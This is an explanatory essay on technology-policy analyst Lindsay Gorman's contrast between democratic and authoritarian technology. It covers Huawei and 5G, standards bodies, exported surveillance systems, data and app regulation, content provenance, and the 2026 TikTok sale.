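# Lindsay Gorman on democratic versus authoritarian technology

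## What Gorman means by democratic and authoritarian technology

Lindsay Gorman, a technology-policy analyst trained as a physicist, describes the worldwide competition over technology as a contest between two ways of governing it. In the democratic approach, which she associates with the United States and its allies, openness, transparency and individual rights limit what companies and governments may do with networks, data and software. In the authoritarian approach, which she associates above all with the People's Republic of China, states use much the same tools for surveillance, censorship and control. She therefore argues that democracies should work together to stay ahead in the most important technologies and refuse to copy authoritarian methods.

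She developed the idea partly in a think tank and partly in government. She was a fellow for emerging technologies at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic policy organisation in Washington. She then worked in the Biden White House, advising on new technologies and their effects on security and democracy, before returning to the Alliance to head its technology and geopolitics team. She is now managing director and senior fellow of GMF Technology, the fund's technology programme, according to GMF and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

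### The framing in 2024

Gorman stated the framing most concisely in February 2024, before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Speaking for herself and not for her employer, she said in *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries* that the United States and its partners were in "an existential technology contest" with China over which values would govern the systems that people everywhere rely on. She contrasted openness, transparency, freedom and democracy, "albeit imperfect", with "surveillance, censorship, autocracy, and control".

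With this two-word concession, Gorman avoids having to claim that everything an American company sells is democratic. Later in the same testimony, she gives an example of the imperfection, saying that the United States has "largely failed" to protect sensitive personal data through federal law. But her framing still offers only two options, with imperfection as a flaw within one of them. The larger readers think that flaw is, the less informative they will find the dichotomy, and the testimony does little to establish how large it is.

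Gorman usually uses "technology" to mean a technology stack rather than a single device. The stack is the layers of a digital system, from networks through data, devices and applications up to the rules that govern them. Her standard example is the Future Internet, her term from an earlier report for the infrastructure, applications and governance rules that will shape digital connectivity over about 30 years. She told the subcommittee that an advantage in one layer helps in the others. In her account, awarding a contract for mobile-network equipment is therefore also a decision about who will later shape the applications and the rules.

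### Where the idea came from

In June 1989, Ronald Reagan predicted in London that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarian control. IE University, a Spanish institution that later worked with the US State Department on technology and democracy, opens a text on the subject with that line. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and a generation of Western policy rested on the belief that more connection meant more freedom.

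Gorman disputed that belief thirty years later in *A Silicon Curtain is Descending*, an essay for a German Marshall Fund collection on the events of 1989. She pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party had sent tanks against protesters in Tiananmen Square months before the Wall fell, and that when the internet reached China in the 1990s, "the seeds of control entered with it". The same innovations gave tools to activists and censors, and their effect on freedom depended on how states chose to use them.

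Much of the essay concerns the weaknesses of democracies. Gorman described a data disadvantage: machine-learning systems need very many examples, often labelled by hand, and a state with weak privacy and labour laws can gather and label them more cheaply. She also described an "explainability handicap". A system that weighs a hundred factors and refuses someone a loan generally cannot provide a reason, which is a problem for a government that answers to courts and voters but not for an autocrat. She had the same worry about genetic data, which autocrats can collect "largely at will".

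She proposed joint action by like-minded countries, shared investment in "technical offset solutions" such as privacy-preserving machine learning and explainable AI, and ethical standards for new technologies. She feared that democracies would lose the ability to win over "teetering states", countries neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, because they could no longer offer both liberal values and the stronger economy. In her view, economic superiority did at least as much as radio broadcasts to bring down the Berlin Wall.

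Later evidence for the data argument is mixed. In *Technology* (2025), her German Marshall Fund brief for the second Trump administration, Gorman credited the United States with "a head start on generative AI models", so any advantage China gained from looser privacy rules had not decided that race. The brief also reports that Chinese firms make nearly two-thirds of the world's electric vehicles and more than three-quarters of their batteries. She could cite those figures in support, though privacy law has little to do with either industry.

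Gorman set out the rule against copying the rival in 2020, in "How Democracies Can Win the Information Contest", an essay for *The Washington Quarterly* written with Laura Rosenberger, then director of the Alliance for Securing Democracy. They divided the contest into information itself, the architecture that carries it (systems, platforms, companies), and the laws, standards and norms that govern both, which is recognisably an early version of the stack. They concentrated on information itself, where they found a paradox. According to the extracts in Democracy Digest's *Reframe ‘information warfare’ to capitalize on democracies’ advantage*, a democracy that simply quashes hostile information damages the openness it means to defend and helps to create the controlled information environment that its opponents want. Democracies have to align their tactics with their worldview deliberately,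 whereas for authoritarian states the two already match.

Rosenberger and Gorman wanted a civilian body to coordinate the government's work in this area, with no authority to remove content. It should share threat assessments with online platforms and leave much of the talking to people outside government. They cited Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which has published a yearly report on Russian influence since 2016, as a model of public assessment. They were warning against adopting an authoritarian rival's methods to compete with it, which can be called authoritarian mimicry.

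### "Techno-democracies" is other people's word

Gorman uses the words "democratic", "autocratic" and "authoritarian". In congressional testimony in 2023 she also spoke of "techno-authoritarianism", the use and export of technology to strengthen authoritarian rule. She does not use "techno-democracies" or "techno-autocracies", terms often used by writers on this subject, in the 2019 essay, the 2024 testimony or the 2025 brief. An older National Press Foundation biography of her comes closest to these paired labels, as it refers to China's "techno-authoritarian rise" and a "democratic approach to emerging technologies".

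A prominent early use of "techno-democracies" is in the title of Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine's Foreign Affairs article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). They meant countries with leading technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy, and they proposed an informal group of twelve. Antony Blinken, about to become secretary of state, added the opposing term when he called on techno-democracies to defend their values against "techno-autocracies", as Persuasion's *Democracy Dies in Disinformation* recounts. In July 2021, the American Institute of Physics reported him as saying that it was not enough to "highlight the horrors of techno-authoritarianism" and that democracies needed a model of their own. The term later reached industry when Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who went on to run global affairs at Meta, appealed in *The Future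 of Speech Online* to "the world's techno-democracies" to protect the open internet.

The term "techno-democracy" classifies a whole country as either in or out. Gorman mostly applies "democratic" and "authoritarian" to models and technologies, so a democratic country can still build something undemocratic. She doesn't always keep to this usage. The 2025 brief recommends that Congress legislate on "autocratic apps", with TikTok as the first case, and there "autocratic" refers to where the owner is based.

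The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China’s Digital Rise* objects that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies would leave out "digital swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the competition takes place. The objection is awkward for Gorman too, although she did not propose the club. The excluded countries resemble the teetering states she worried about in 2019, and the forums she has worked in and defended, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia), are small groups of partners.

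### The argument, step by step

Gorman nowhere sets the reasoning out in order, but one can assemble it from the essays and the testimony.

Gorman's distinction starts with the relationship between a government and the companies under its jurisdiction. In a democracy, courts, legislatures and the press can check what the state asks of a company. Gorman doubts that Chinese companies have comparable protection from the Communist Party, and in 2019 she stressed that the party's relationship with the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei was opaque.

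Those rules affect what companies build and which data they can use. A lender that must justify its refusals in court has a reason to want software whose decisions can be explained. Without a privacy law, a company has much less reason to design a product that collects little data.

Gorman expects the export of such systems to have two effects. The first is dependence, because in a crisis companies answerable to Beijing could hold another country's networks hostage. She cites Vietnam, where Chinese investors froze energy projects and hackers linked to China attacked airports after disputes over the South China Sea. The frozen projects do show dependence, but hackers can break into an airport's screens whoever made them, so the attacks are evidence of Beijing's willingness to coerce more than of a supplier's leverage. The second effect is the spread of norms. Gorman wrote in 2019 that countries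 including Zimbabwe, Malaysia and Ecuador had signed up for Chinese city-surveillance packages, and that the equipment came with training and an "authoritarian worldview in tow".

If all this holds, whoever leads will strongly influence how other countries live with the technology. The 2025 brief describes the stakes as "whether these systems are built and governed to underpin or undermine freedom". No single democracy can match China across every layer, so democracies have to lead together. They also have to do so without copying China, because otherwise their lead would bring none of the freedom that was the reason for seeking it.

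The argument rests on three premises. The wording here is a reconstruction, not Gorman's own.

1. Technology carries its maker's governance. A system built under authoritarian rule brings some of that rule to the places that install it.
2. The important line runs between regimes. Differences between democracies and autocracies matter more than differences among democracies, or between companies and the public inside them.
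3. A democratic lead produces freer outcomes. If democracies win the competition, people end up with more privacy, more open information and more control over the systems they use.

These are all empirical claims, and Gorman's own writings give reasons for caution about each. She said in 2019 that exported surveillance packages often arrive without any privacy or human-rights framework. That suggests a buyer with good laws could supply one, which would make the maker's governance less important. She also wrote that Western companies, "wittingly or unwittingly", had helped to build China's surveillance state, which puts some of the responsibility on democracies. The claim about freer outcomes depends heavily on the ban on mimicry, because a democracy could win the race by dropping the protections that made its technology preferable.

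### Countering one model and building another

GMF Technology divides its work along the same lines as Gorman's argument. The German Marshall Fund's *GMF Tech* describes "two intersecting undertakings". One is to contest China's growing technological leadership, with tools including industrial policy, export controls and investment screening. The other is to develop a "positive, rights-respecting vision for democratic innovation" at a time when, the Fund adds, autocracy is rising "including within democratic societies". Gorman's 2025 brief covers both. She asked for a new multilateral export-control regime and joint screening of investment flowing to China, but also for joint pilots of privacy-preserving machine learning. She also proposed a "democratic biodata initiative" to pool genetic data with partners such as the Quad. She had earlier named the collection of such data as an authoritarian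 advantage, so the word "democratic" has to distinguish her proposal from what authoritarian states do. Presumably it means consent and privacy rules, but the brief does not spell them out.

The Biden White House issued the fullest official version of the programme, the fact sheet *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023), on 29 March for the second Summit for Democracy. Its themes are internet freedom, countering the misuse of technology, and shaping emerging technologies around human rights. Gorman's biographies, including the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Lindsay Gorman*, call her the "principal architect" of this agenda, though the fact sheet names no author.

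To counter authoritarian technology, President Biden signed an order restricting the government's use of commercial spyware, and the United States and more than twenty other governments endorsed a voluntary code for weighing human rights in export controls. To build democratic technology, the administration had put over $17 million into a fund for tools that get around censorship. It had also run prize competitions with Britain for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts learn from data while limiting how much the analysis reveals about any individual. The competitions resemble the technical offsets that Gorman recommended in 2019.

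The administration acknowledged that misuse occurs "in both autocracies and democracies alike" and cited commercial spyware as evidence. But the order barred only the operational use of spyware that posed security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. Improper use by American agencies was not a criterion. Governments are also hard to sort by regime in practice. The 36 that drafted the accompanying principles on surveillance included Tunisia, whose president had dissolved parliament the year before.

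Democracy-affirming technologies are the most distinctive item in the positive half. The German Marshall Fund's *Democratic by Design*, a May 2025 report by Gorman and three colleagues, defines them as technologies "intentionally designed to protect and promote democratic values". Its main example is content provenance, a response to deepfakes (synthetic images, video and audio that imitate real people). Gorman wrote in the 2025 brief that GMF's tracker had found 177 election deepfakes in 31 countries in about a year.

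Provenance tools do not detect fakes but attach a tamper-resistant record to a picture or video, showing where it came from and what has happened to it since. Gorman compares this record to a list of ingredients. A camera can create it when the photographer takes the picture, editing software can add to it, and a news site can display it to the reader. By early 2025 the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group behind the effort, had 3,700 members, and Nikon, Fujifilm and Leica had built the feature into cameras.

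The approach fits the 2020 essay well because it gives readers information without requiring anyone to remove content or giving the state more power over it. Its weakness is coverage. A missing record proves nothing as long as most genuine pictures lack one, and a record is of little use if the platform strips it out or hides it. GMF's first recommendation is therefore that platforms and newsrooms build such tools into their products. Membership figures measure industry support, but they don't show whether voters who see the labels are any harder to fool.

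Another example in the report is directly relevant to the claim that technology carries its maker's governance. At a GMF hackathon in 2024, one team built a prototype that uses facial recognition to search the internet for deepfakes of its user. Facial recognition was Gorman's leading example of authoritarian technology in 2019, when she described the camera network that tracks Uyghurs in Xinjiang. GMF counts the prototype as democracy-affirming because of what it does and whom it serves. That seems reasonable, but it means that designers can use the same technique for opposite purposes, and that the maker's nationality is at best a rough guide to which purpose it will serve.

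## Internet infrastructure and technical standards

Gorman first worked out her framing in detail when writing about the networks that carry the internet. In 2020 European governments were deciding whether Huawei could supply their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, and American diplomats were pressing them to refuse because Beijing might use the equipment to spy. Gorman (2020), in *A Future Internet For Democracies*, also wanted Huawei kept out, but she thought the focus on espionage showed "strategic myopia" because a country could prevent all spying and still end up with networks, applications and rules that suited the Chinese Communist Party.

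### How an advantage moves up the stack

Gorman divided the Future Internet into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of 5G, its successor 6G and the protocols that move data across them. The application layer consists of connected cars, street lights, factories and city command centres, which run on those networks and produce most of the data. The governance layer consists of the standards, laws and habits that determine who may collect that data and for what purpose.

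An advantage in network infrastructure helps a company compete in the technologies built on it. Gorman wrote that Huawei could undercut its competitors by 20 to 30% with the help of more than $75 billion in state support. Once Huawei has equipped a country's network, it has a head start in selling "smart city" products there, which come with training for police and officials. Revenue from today's networks also pays for research into the next ones. A company whose patents become part of a global standard collects fees from everyone who uses it. Chinese firms held 36% of the patents essential to 5G, though Gorman acknowledged a dispute over how to measure patent strength.

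The debate over whether Huawei equipment enabled spying had stalled for lack of proof. The head of France's cybersecurity agency said in January 2020 that nobody had found a Huawei "smoking gun" in Europe. Gorman replied that 5G depends heavily on software, which a supplier can change remotely, so equipment that passes inspection may not be safe a year later. British inspectors could not confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. She also thought it was not enough to exclude Huawei from only the most sensitive parts of a network, because spies could take personal and commercial data from the rest. She saw dependence on Huawei as a separate danger, because it could give Beijing leverage over a network's owner even if no data leaked.

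Gorman's main evidence that dependence can be used as a weapon again comes from Vietnam, where energy projects were frozen in 2014 and a 2016 airport hack forced staff in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City to check passengers in by hand. She inferred that in a dispute, Beijing could have Huawei or ZTE, the other big Chinese equipment maker, shut off networks they had built. Neither incident involved what she fears, a supplier shutting off its own customer's network.

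Gorman's German example complicates her case for keeping Chinese infrastructure out of democracies. In December 2019 China's ambassador in Berlin warned of "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei, and hinted that China might declare German cars unsafe. A quarter of the vehicles sold in China the year before were German. Gorman took the threat as a strong reason to exclude Chinese infrastructure, but the ambassador's leverage came from German car sales in China, and Germany would have been just as exposed to it without any Huawei equipment.

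### Who writes the standards

Gorman found that China had nearly twice as many full voting members as the United States in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where engineers from companies, universities and government institutes write the specifications for mobile networks. She counted 93 American members and 174 based in China on the August 2020 membership list, though the endnote explaining the count gives 176 for China. The count excludes 14 members based in Taiwan. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that formally adopts many of the standards, Chinese members chaired twice as many groups working on new technologies as Americans did, although the ITU had more American members overall.

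Membership is a rough measure of influence. 3GPP normally works by consensus, and this tally counts a small institute the same as Huawei. Counting by location can also hide ownership, since Huawei's American subsidiary is a member of the US standards organisation. It is also odd that Gorman counts only the United States among democracies, since she argues that democracies compete together, and two of Huawei's largest rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, are Swedish and Finnish.

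Her account of a 2016 vote is better evidence of coordination. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo first supported a data-encoding method developed by the American firm Qualcomm, but at a later meeting it voted for Huawei's alternative, polar coding. When the episode caused an outcry in China, Lenovo's founder publicly explained the company's votes and wrote that Chinese companies "should be united".

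Gorman also described close ties between UN agencies and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad. The ITU, then led by the Chinese engineer Houlin Zhao, agreed in May 2017 to collaborate on Belt and Road projects. That September the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific published a study suggesting that cooperation with China could increase its members' support for the initiative. Meanwhile, China was writing clauses on technical standards into its Belt and Road agreements, which gave its own standards a foothold regardless of what the international bodies decided.

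Some of this evidence is weak. Gorman counted at least 15 mentions of China and its institutions, and none of any other country, in a 2019 statement on AI by the ITU's deputy head. But he was inviting "more Chinese companies" to a summit and seems to have been addressing a Chinese audience. Gorman also wrote before Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Zhao as head of the ITU in January 2023.

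### The policies she derived

The United States had no cellular equipment maker with a significant market share, so it could not replace Huawei alone. Gorman therefore turned to the D10, a group of ten democracies that Britain had proposed (the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea). She wanted it to create a "Trusted Internet" standard based on the Prague Proposals, security principles from 2019 whose criteria include the rule of law in a supplier's home country. The principles name no country, but a Chinese company would struggle to pass a rule-of-law test. Countries outside the D10 could also earn the standard's certificate, which D10 members would consider when deciding which countries to support for membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

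Gorman proposed that allies monitor proceedings at standards bodies and coordinate before important meetings. This comes close to authoritarian mimicry, because she objects to bloc coordination when China does it. To avoid this, she would have companies mostly argue for technical features, while governments step in against attempts to manipulate the process or weaken rights. She doesn't keep to this division entirely, since she also asked the US standards agency to study an alternative to polar coding in later versions of 5G because of the political pressure behind polar coding's adoption.

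Gorman suggested that NATO count part of the extra cost of secure networks towards its members' target of spending 2% of national income on defence. In June 2025 the allies adopted a broader version of the idea. Their new target is 5%, of which up to 1.5 percentage points may cover items such as protecting infrastructure and defending networks. Gorman also supported a $500 million fund to help poorer countries build trusted networks faster.

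In her 2024 House testimony, Gorman cited examples of such financing. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, had committed up to $500 million to a Vodafone-led operator in Ethiopia on condition that it avoid Huawei and ZTE. It had also promised $190 million for an undersea cable linking Singapore, Indonesia and the United States. But she acknowledged that Europe was still getting most of its 5G equipment from Chinese companies in 2022.

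Gorman wanted Congress to avoid a repeat with 6G by funding international research centres and requiring an intelligence assessment of 6G's security risks. She also wanted it to set timetables for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. She supported Open RAN, a design that lets operators combine antennas and software from different makers, because it could bring new suppliers into the market. She asked for a five-to-ten-year budget line for the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Quad, to protect their work from "changing political winds".

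### What became of the alliances

The Trade and Technology Council held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024 and none in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The United States and the EU negotiated over tariffs instead, and in July 2025 they announced a framework with duties of 15% on most European goods. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) noted that the framework's effect on the EU's enforcement of digital rules against American firms was uncertain.

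The D10 never became an organisation. Britain invited Australia, India and South Korea, along with South Africa, to the G7 summit it hosted in 2021, but no shared trust standard followed. The Quad proved more durable. Its foreign ministers launched a critical-minerals initiative in July 2025, although the leaders' summit due in India that year did not take place. By February 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026), Vice President JD Vance was proposing a minerals trade bloc to 55 countries, including Australia, India and Japan. Such a bloc would be much less closely tied to democracy than the group Gorman had in mind.

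European policy on Huawei has moved slowly toward Gorman's position. In 2020 she expected a German security law to set requirements that Huawei could not meet. Germany reached only a tentative agreement in July 2024, which Ruhlig (2025) judges largely symbolic and attributes to divided institutions and reluctance to give up Chinese technology. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not allow Huawei in 6G networks (Trivium China, *Germany to ban Huawei gear in 6G networks*, 2025). The EU is also considering a law that would let the European Commission name high-risk suppliers and ban their components. Its 2020 guidelines left that choice to each member state.

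Huawei has meanwhile increased its share of the global telecoms equipment market despite American export controls, according to the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025).

### Mapping China's presence, country by country

GMF Technology has turned Gorman's stack into a research method. For the series on the German Marshall Fund's *Wired for Influence* page, researchers map Chinese companies and state bodies across a country's technology. They use five layers instead of her three, with data centres and devices as separate layers. The series covers Germany, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and follows a 2022 study of five countries in the Global South. Gorman developed the analytical structure and supervised the Serbian study with her deputy, Astrid Ziebarth. She travelled to Belgrade for it in 2024. Sharinee Jagtiani wrote the Serbian study, and its conclusions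 are her own.

Jagtiani (2025), in *Deep Down in the Stack*, combined official documents, press investigations and interviews with Serbian civil society groups. She found Chinese firms nearly everywhere:

- **Networks:** Huawei began a €150 million upgrade of the landlines of Telekom Srbija, the state-owned operator with 57% of broadband subscribers, in 2016.
- **Data centres:** Huawei rents space in the state data centre at Kragujevac and supplies its cloud equipment, which Serbia bought with a Chinese government grant.
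- **Devices:** Serbia uses Chinese border scanners, armed drones and street cameras.
- **Applications:** The genetics company BGI helped to set up the country's first genome-sequencing centre, and the Chinese firm NetDragon agreed to build a national education management system.

Jagtiani describes her survey as indicative rather than exhaustive. Its method records presence well but measures control less well, because it does not scrutinise Western suppliers as closely. IBM was the first commercial tenant at Kragujevac, and in 2022 Huawei held 11% of the Serbian data-centre market, behind Japan's Fujitsu with 13%.

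### Does the maker's governance come with the equipment?

Jagtiani found China established in every layer except governance, the layer that matters most for Gorman's premise that technology carries its maker's governance. Serbia's data-protection law is almost a translation of the EU's, but it works badly for domestic reasons. Fines are capped at about €17,000, the data-protection commissioner lacks resources, and, according to a Serbian digital-rights researcher, the government treated the law as a formality for joining the EU. Chinese equipment gives such a government more to misuse, but Jagtiani's evidence does not show that the equipment made the government careless about privacy. In 2021 and 2022, ministers proposed legalising biometric surveillance, but each time they withdrew the bill after public objections or consultation.

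Central Asia complicates the premise in another way, because a country can evidently buy its equipment from one authoritarian power and borrow its laws from another. The Central Asian study in the German Marshall Fund's *China Tech Stack Reports* emphasises China's growing control over the region's technology, but it presents Russia's regulatory influence as the one that could shape the rules.

Recent research better supports the separate claim about dependence. *Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource*, published in August 2026 by NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, describes four stages. Chinese vendors first meet an urgent need for hardware. They then supply the software and AI platforms that officials use every day. Next, host governments adapt their regulations to suit these systems. Finally, the vendors use the project as a model for the next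 market. By then the cost of switching may be prohibitive. The European Values Center's *China’s Digital Footprint Expands Through Serbia* reports something like the last stage in the Balkans, where Chinese systems are spreading through Serbia's regional business links.

The third stage is a more plausible mechanism for Gorman's argument than a direct transfer of values, since a government may rewrite its rules simply to keep its systems running. But this could happen with any dominant supplier. Europeans worry about American control of their cloud services, for example, though few of them attribute the problem to American authoritarianism.

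*Competing for the Middle Ground in Internet Governance*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, counters that buyers know what they are doing, and that an East-versus-West picture ignores the agency of countries that fit neither side. Its most telling example is India, which would have been a founding member of the D10. The Indian government sees Chinese technology as a threat to its independence, but it also blocks online content mainly for political reasons, and India scored 49 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of internet freedom.

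Serbia has also made its own choices. In 2020 it promised Washington that it would keep "untrusted vendors" out of its 5G networks, but the final text omitted a five-year deadline for removing their equipment. Huawei opened an innovation centre in Belgrade soon afterwards. Telekom Srbija has since bought 5G base stations from Ericsson and Nokia, but the government has still not ruled Huawei out. Dylan Welch, who wrote the GMF study, told The Times of Central Asia that governments in that region "are aware of these challenges". But speakers at the Washington launch of the GMF studies said that countries struggle to drop an established vendor even when a rival offers better technology.

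In her 2020 report, Gorman argued that the first companies into a market influence how a society thinks about privacy and dissent. She named Kenya, Tanzania, Vietnam and Zimbabwe as countries that passed harsh cybercrime laws after installing Huawei networks and surveillance products. That sequence is weak evidence that Huawei changed these countries' politics. Vietnam was a one-party state long before Huawei arrived, and it is also her main example of a country defying Beijing. Gorman did not deny that buyers make their own choices. She accepted that much of the developing world would not ban Huawei and wanted policy fitted to local conditions, and her plan to finance alternatives makes sense only if governments would accept a better offer.

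The premise looks stronger for standards than for equipment. In 2019 the ITU adopted a street-light standard, proposed by ZTE and China Mobile, that allows but does not require video cameras. The same year Huawei proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. Gorman warned that it would help states cut off parts of the network and silence individual users. Any country that adopted such a protocol would have the means of control built in, whatever its laws were at the time.

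The buyer's own institutions matter more for equipment already in place, and Jagtiani's recommendations reflect this. She wants Western lenders to invest in alternatives to Chinese suppliers, and she also wants the EU to pay for a stronger data-protection commissioner in Belgrade.

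## Surveillance, personal data and apps

Gorman's concern about networks is largely about the data they carry. In her 2020 report on the Future Internet, she wrote that who stores, handles, accesses and shares data, and how, is "central to the distinction between democracy and autocracy". She was asking Congress for a privacy law at the time, so this distinction was partly one that the United States had yet to create. She argued that such a law would further distinguish private firms' surveillance for profit from the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance for control.

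Gorman (2021), in *China's Data Ambitions*, an essay for the National Bureau of Asian Research, illustrated the difference with Chinese legislation. Beijing was then drafting a personal-information law that borrowed the idea of consumer privacy from Europe, but she expected it to restrain companies and not the state. Chinese rules also kept large amounts of data inside the country while Chinese companies gathered more abroad. In 2020 the Chinese Communist Party had added data to its official list of factors of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology.

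The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* explains how a state can use such data to exert power. Security services can build a case against a dissident by going through their digital traces by hand. They can also feed bulk data into automated systems that sort people into categories and suggest ways to repress them, though officials still make most decisions.

### Systems that promise to predict crime

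The first of Gorman's two mechanisms is the export of policing systems. Her main example is a Huawei promotional video, "Using Technology to Anticipate Crime", in which the public safety secretary of the Brazilian state of Bahia describes a $100 million police command centre. He sees no point in thousands of cameras unless the police analyse the images with facial and number-plate recognition. He expects more arrests as "a preventive measure" and promises that "we won't wait for the crime to happen before we act".

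Another Huawei document was inspired by *Person of Interest*, an American television drama about an all-seeing computer. It proposes using AI to predict crimes by combining video of people's behaviour with government records of their identity, economic status and acquaintances. Gorman objected that arresting people before they have done anything destroys the presumption of innocence.

These are sales materials, and in 2020 Gorman treated them with some caution, noting that police could not easily access private cameras or make sense of so much data. In the 2021 essay she wrote, without that caution, that Huawei's systems in Bahia "are used to 'anticipate crime' and make preventative arrests". Neither work identifies anyone whom the police arrested on a prediction. The tools in the video recognise faces and cars, which helps police find people they are already looking for but does not predict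 anything.

Bahia also had an elected government, and the wish to predict crime did not come from China. American police had been using software to do it for years. Los Angeles used a program called PredPol to forecast where crimes would happen, and Chicago scored individuals on their risk of involvement in a shooting. Both cities had dropped these programs by 2020, after criticism from residents and researchers. Gorman can fairly reply that outsiders could examine the American programs and campaign against them, but people in Bahia could in principle do the same.

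### Applications that collect data and deliver messages

Gorman calls her second mechanism "data in, propaganda out", meaning that an application gathers information about its users and then gives its owner a way to influence them. Her leading example is Global Tone Communication Technology (GTCOM), a translation and data company whose state-owned parent answers to the Chinese Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Gorman drew on research by Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute to report that GTCOM collects material in over 65 languages and that one of its platforms takes in ten terabytes a day. In 2019 the company held a conference under the slogan "Alternative Data: New Oil".

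GTCOM is good evidence for the "data in" half of the mechanism, but the evidence for the "propaganda out" half is thinner. Gorman's examples include an advertising platform in ZTE's street-light standard, plans to make cars into "infotainment spaces" and Huawei's work on "smart tourism". Any of these could carry political messages, but so could an ordinary billboard, and she does not show that any of them did.

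TikTok fits the mechanism better, because one company both collects the data and chooses what each viewer sees. Gorman acknowledged in 2021 that Facebook and YouTube use opaque algorithms too. She thought TikTok posed an additional risk because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, ultimately answered to the Communist Party. She pointed out that few hashtags about the Hong Kong protests appeared on TikTok when they were widespread elsewhere, and cited reports that its algorithm had suppressed material about the Uyghurs. The missing hashtags might reflect censorship or just a different set of users. Gorman conceded that outsiders could hardly check, because companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets.

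Some of the largest losses of American data came from hacks of companies, which a ban on Chinese apps would not have prevented. In 2017 Chinese military hackers stole records on about 145 million people from the credit agency Equifax. The US Justice Department also blamed China for a breach that exposed hundreds of millions of customer records at the Marriott hotel chain.

### Rules for some countries and rules for everyone

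Gorman proposes both rules aimed at authoritarian states and country-agnostic rules, which apply to every company. In 2021 she compared the two approaches. A federal privacy law would limit what any platform could share without its users' consent, and would protect them from American companies as well. But it would leave ordinary people to judge national security risks whenever they clicked "agree", and regulators would struggle to detect manipulation by an algorithm they could not inspect. She leaned towards the alternative, a list of "covered countries", including China, whose information platforms would face extra scrutiny.

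By June 2023, Gorman was recommending both country-agnostic rules and a framework for "autocratic apps". In *European Approaches and Transatlantic Opportunities for Emerging Technology Competitiveness* (Gorman, 2023), she told a commission that advises Congress on China that the United States "would do well" to adopt country-agnostic rules like Europe's, such as a federal privacy law. She added that Europeans were starting to see the limits of such rules for critical infrastructure like 5G. She also asked Congress to develop the framework for apps, which a small coalition of countries could then adopt.

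Gorman gave more detail on the general rules in her 2024 House testimony. She proposed that data brokers, which buy and resell personal information, register with the Federal Trade Commission, pay an annual fee and disclose any foreign ties. Congress would restrict what they could sell without consent. Makers of connected devices would have to meet security standards and report breaches. Her January 2025 brief for the German Marshall Fund focused on the rules for authoritarian states. She called for a forced sale of TikTok, followed by a law that could handle "the next PRC app to go viral".

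The two approaches are compatible because they address different problems. Privacy and security rules reduce the data that hackers can steal and foreigners can buy, while ownership rules address a company that could obey every privacy law and still manipulate its audience. But Congress may adopt only the rules that target foreigners. Gorman makes this easier by presenting privacy law to Congress largely as protection against foreign adversaries, since a law written for that purpose could leave American companies and agencies free to collect data as before.

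Gorman also anticipated that critics would say excluding foreign platforms meant imitating authoritarian states. She answered that a covered-countries rule leaves the market open to everyone except a handful of authoritarian states. That is a real difference in scope from China's policy, but it does little for people who lose a platform they use.

Procedure is a better defence. In a democracy, the legislature has to pass the restriction, the owner can challenge it in court, and the executive has to follow the resulting law. Gorman made a similar argument about TikTok in 2020, when she wrote that "democracies must rely on process" and criticised the "chaos" of the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the app.

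### How the TikTok sale ended

At first the process worked. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. TikTok went offline for several hours. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump ordered that the app keep running while his administration arranged a sale. Investors in rival companies later sued, and their *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that he granted "numerous illegal extensions".

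The TikTok sale closed in January 2026. *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of a new American joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle stores American users' data. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. Trump thanked Xi Jinping for "approving the Deal". ByteDance had offered a similar arrangement, Project Texas, before Congress acted. Fortune (2026) identified the new ownership as the key difference between the two.

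The 2024 law forbids any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation" on the algorithm, so licensing the algorithm seems hard to reconcile with the law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) objected that ByteDance still controls the source code and may be able to manipulate what people see.

The Justice Department's lawyers were more satisfied, concluding in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture operates independently and that ByteDance's stake is below the 20% at which the law treats foreign ownership as control. But they relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for the facts about its safeguards. In August, the White House budget director's *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought 2026) allowed TikTok back onto government devices.

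Outsiders still know little about how the safeguards work. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained in May that the venture had disclosed little about them. Kommersant (2026), citing The Information, reports that a House committee has scheduled a public round table with TikTok for 15 December. The company pulled out of a similar event in August.

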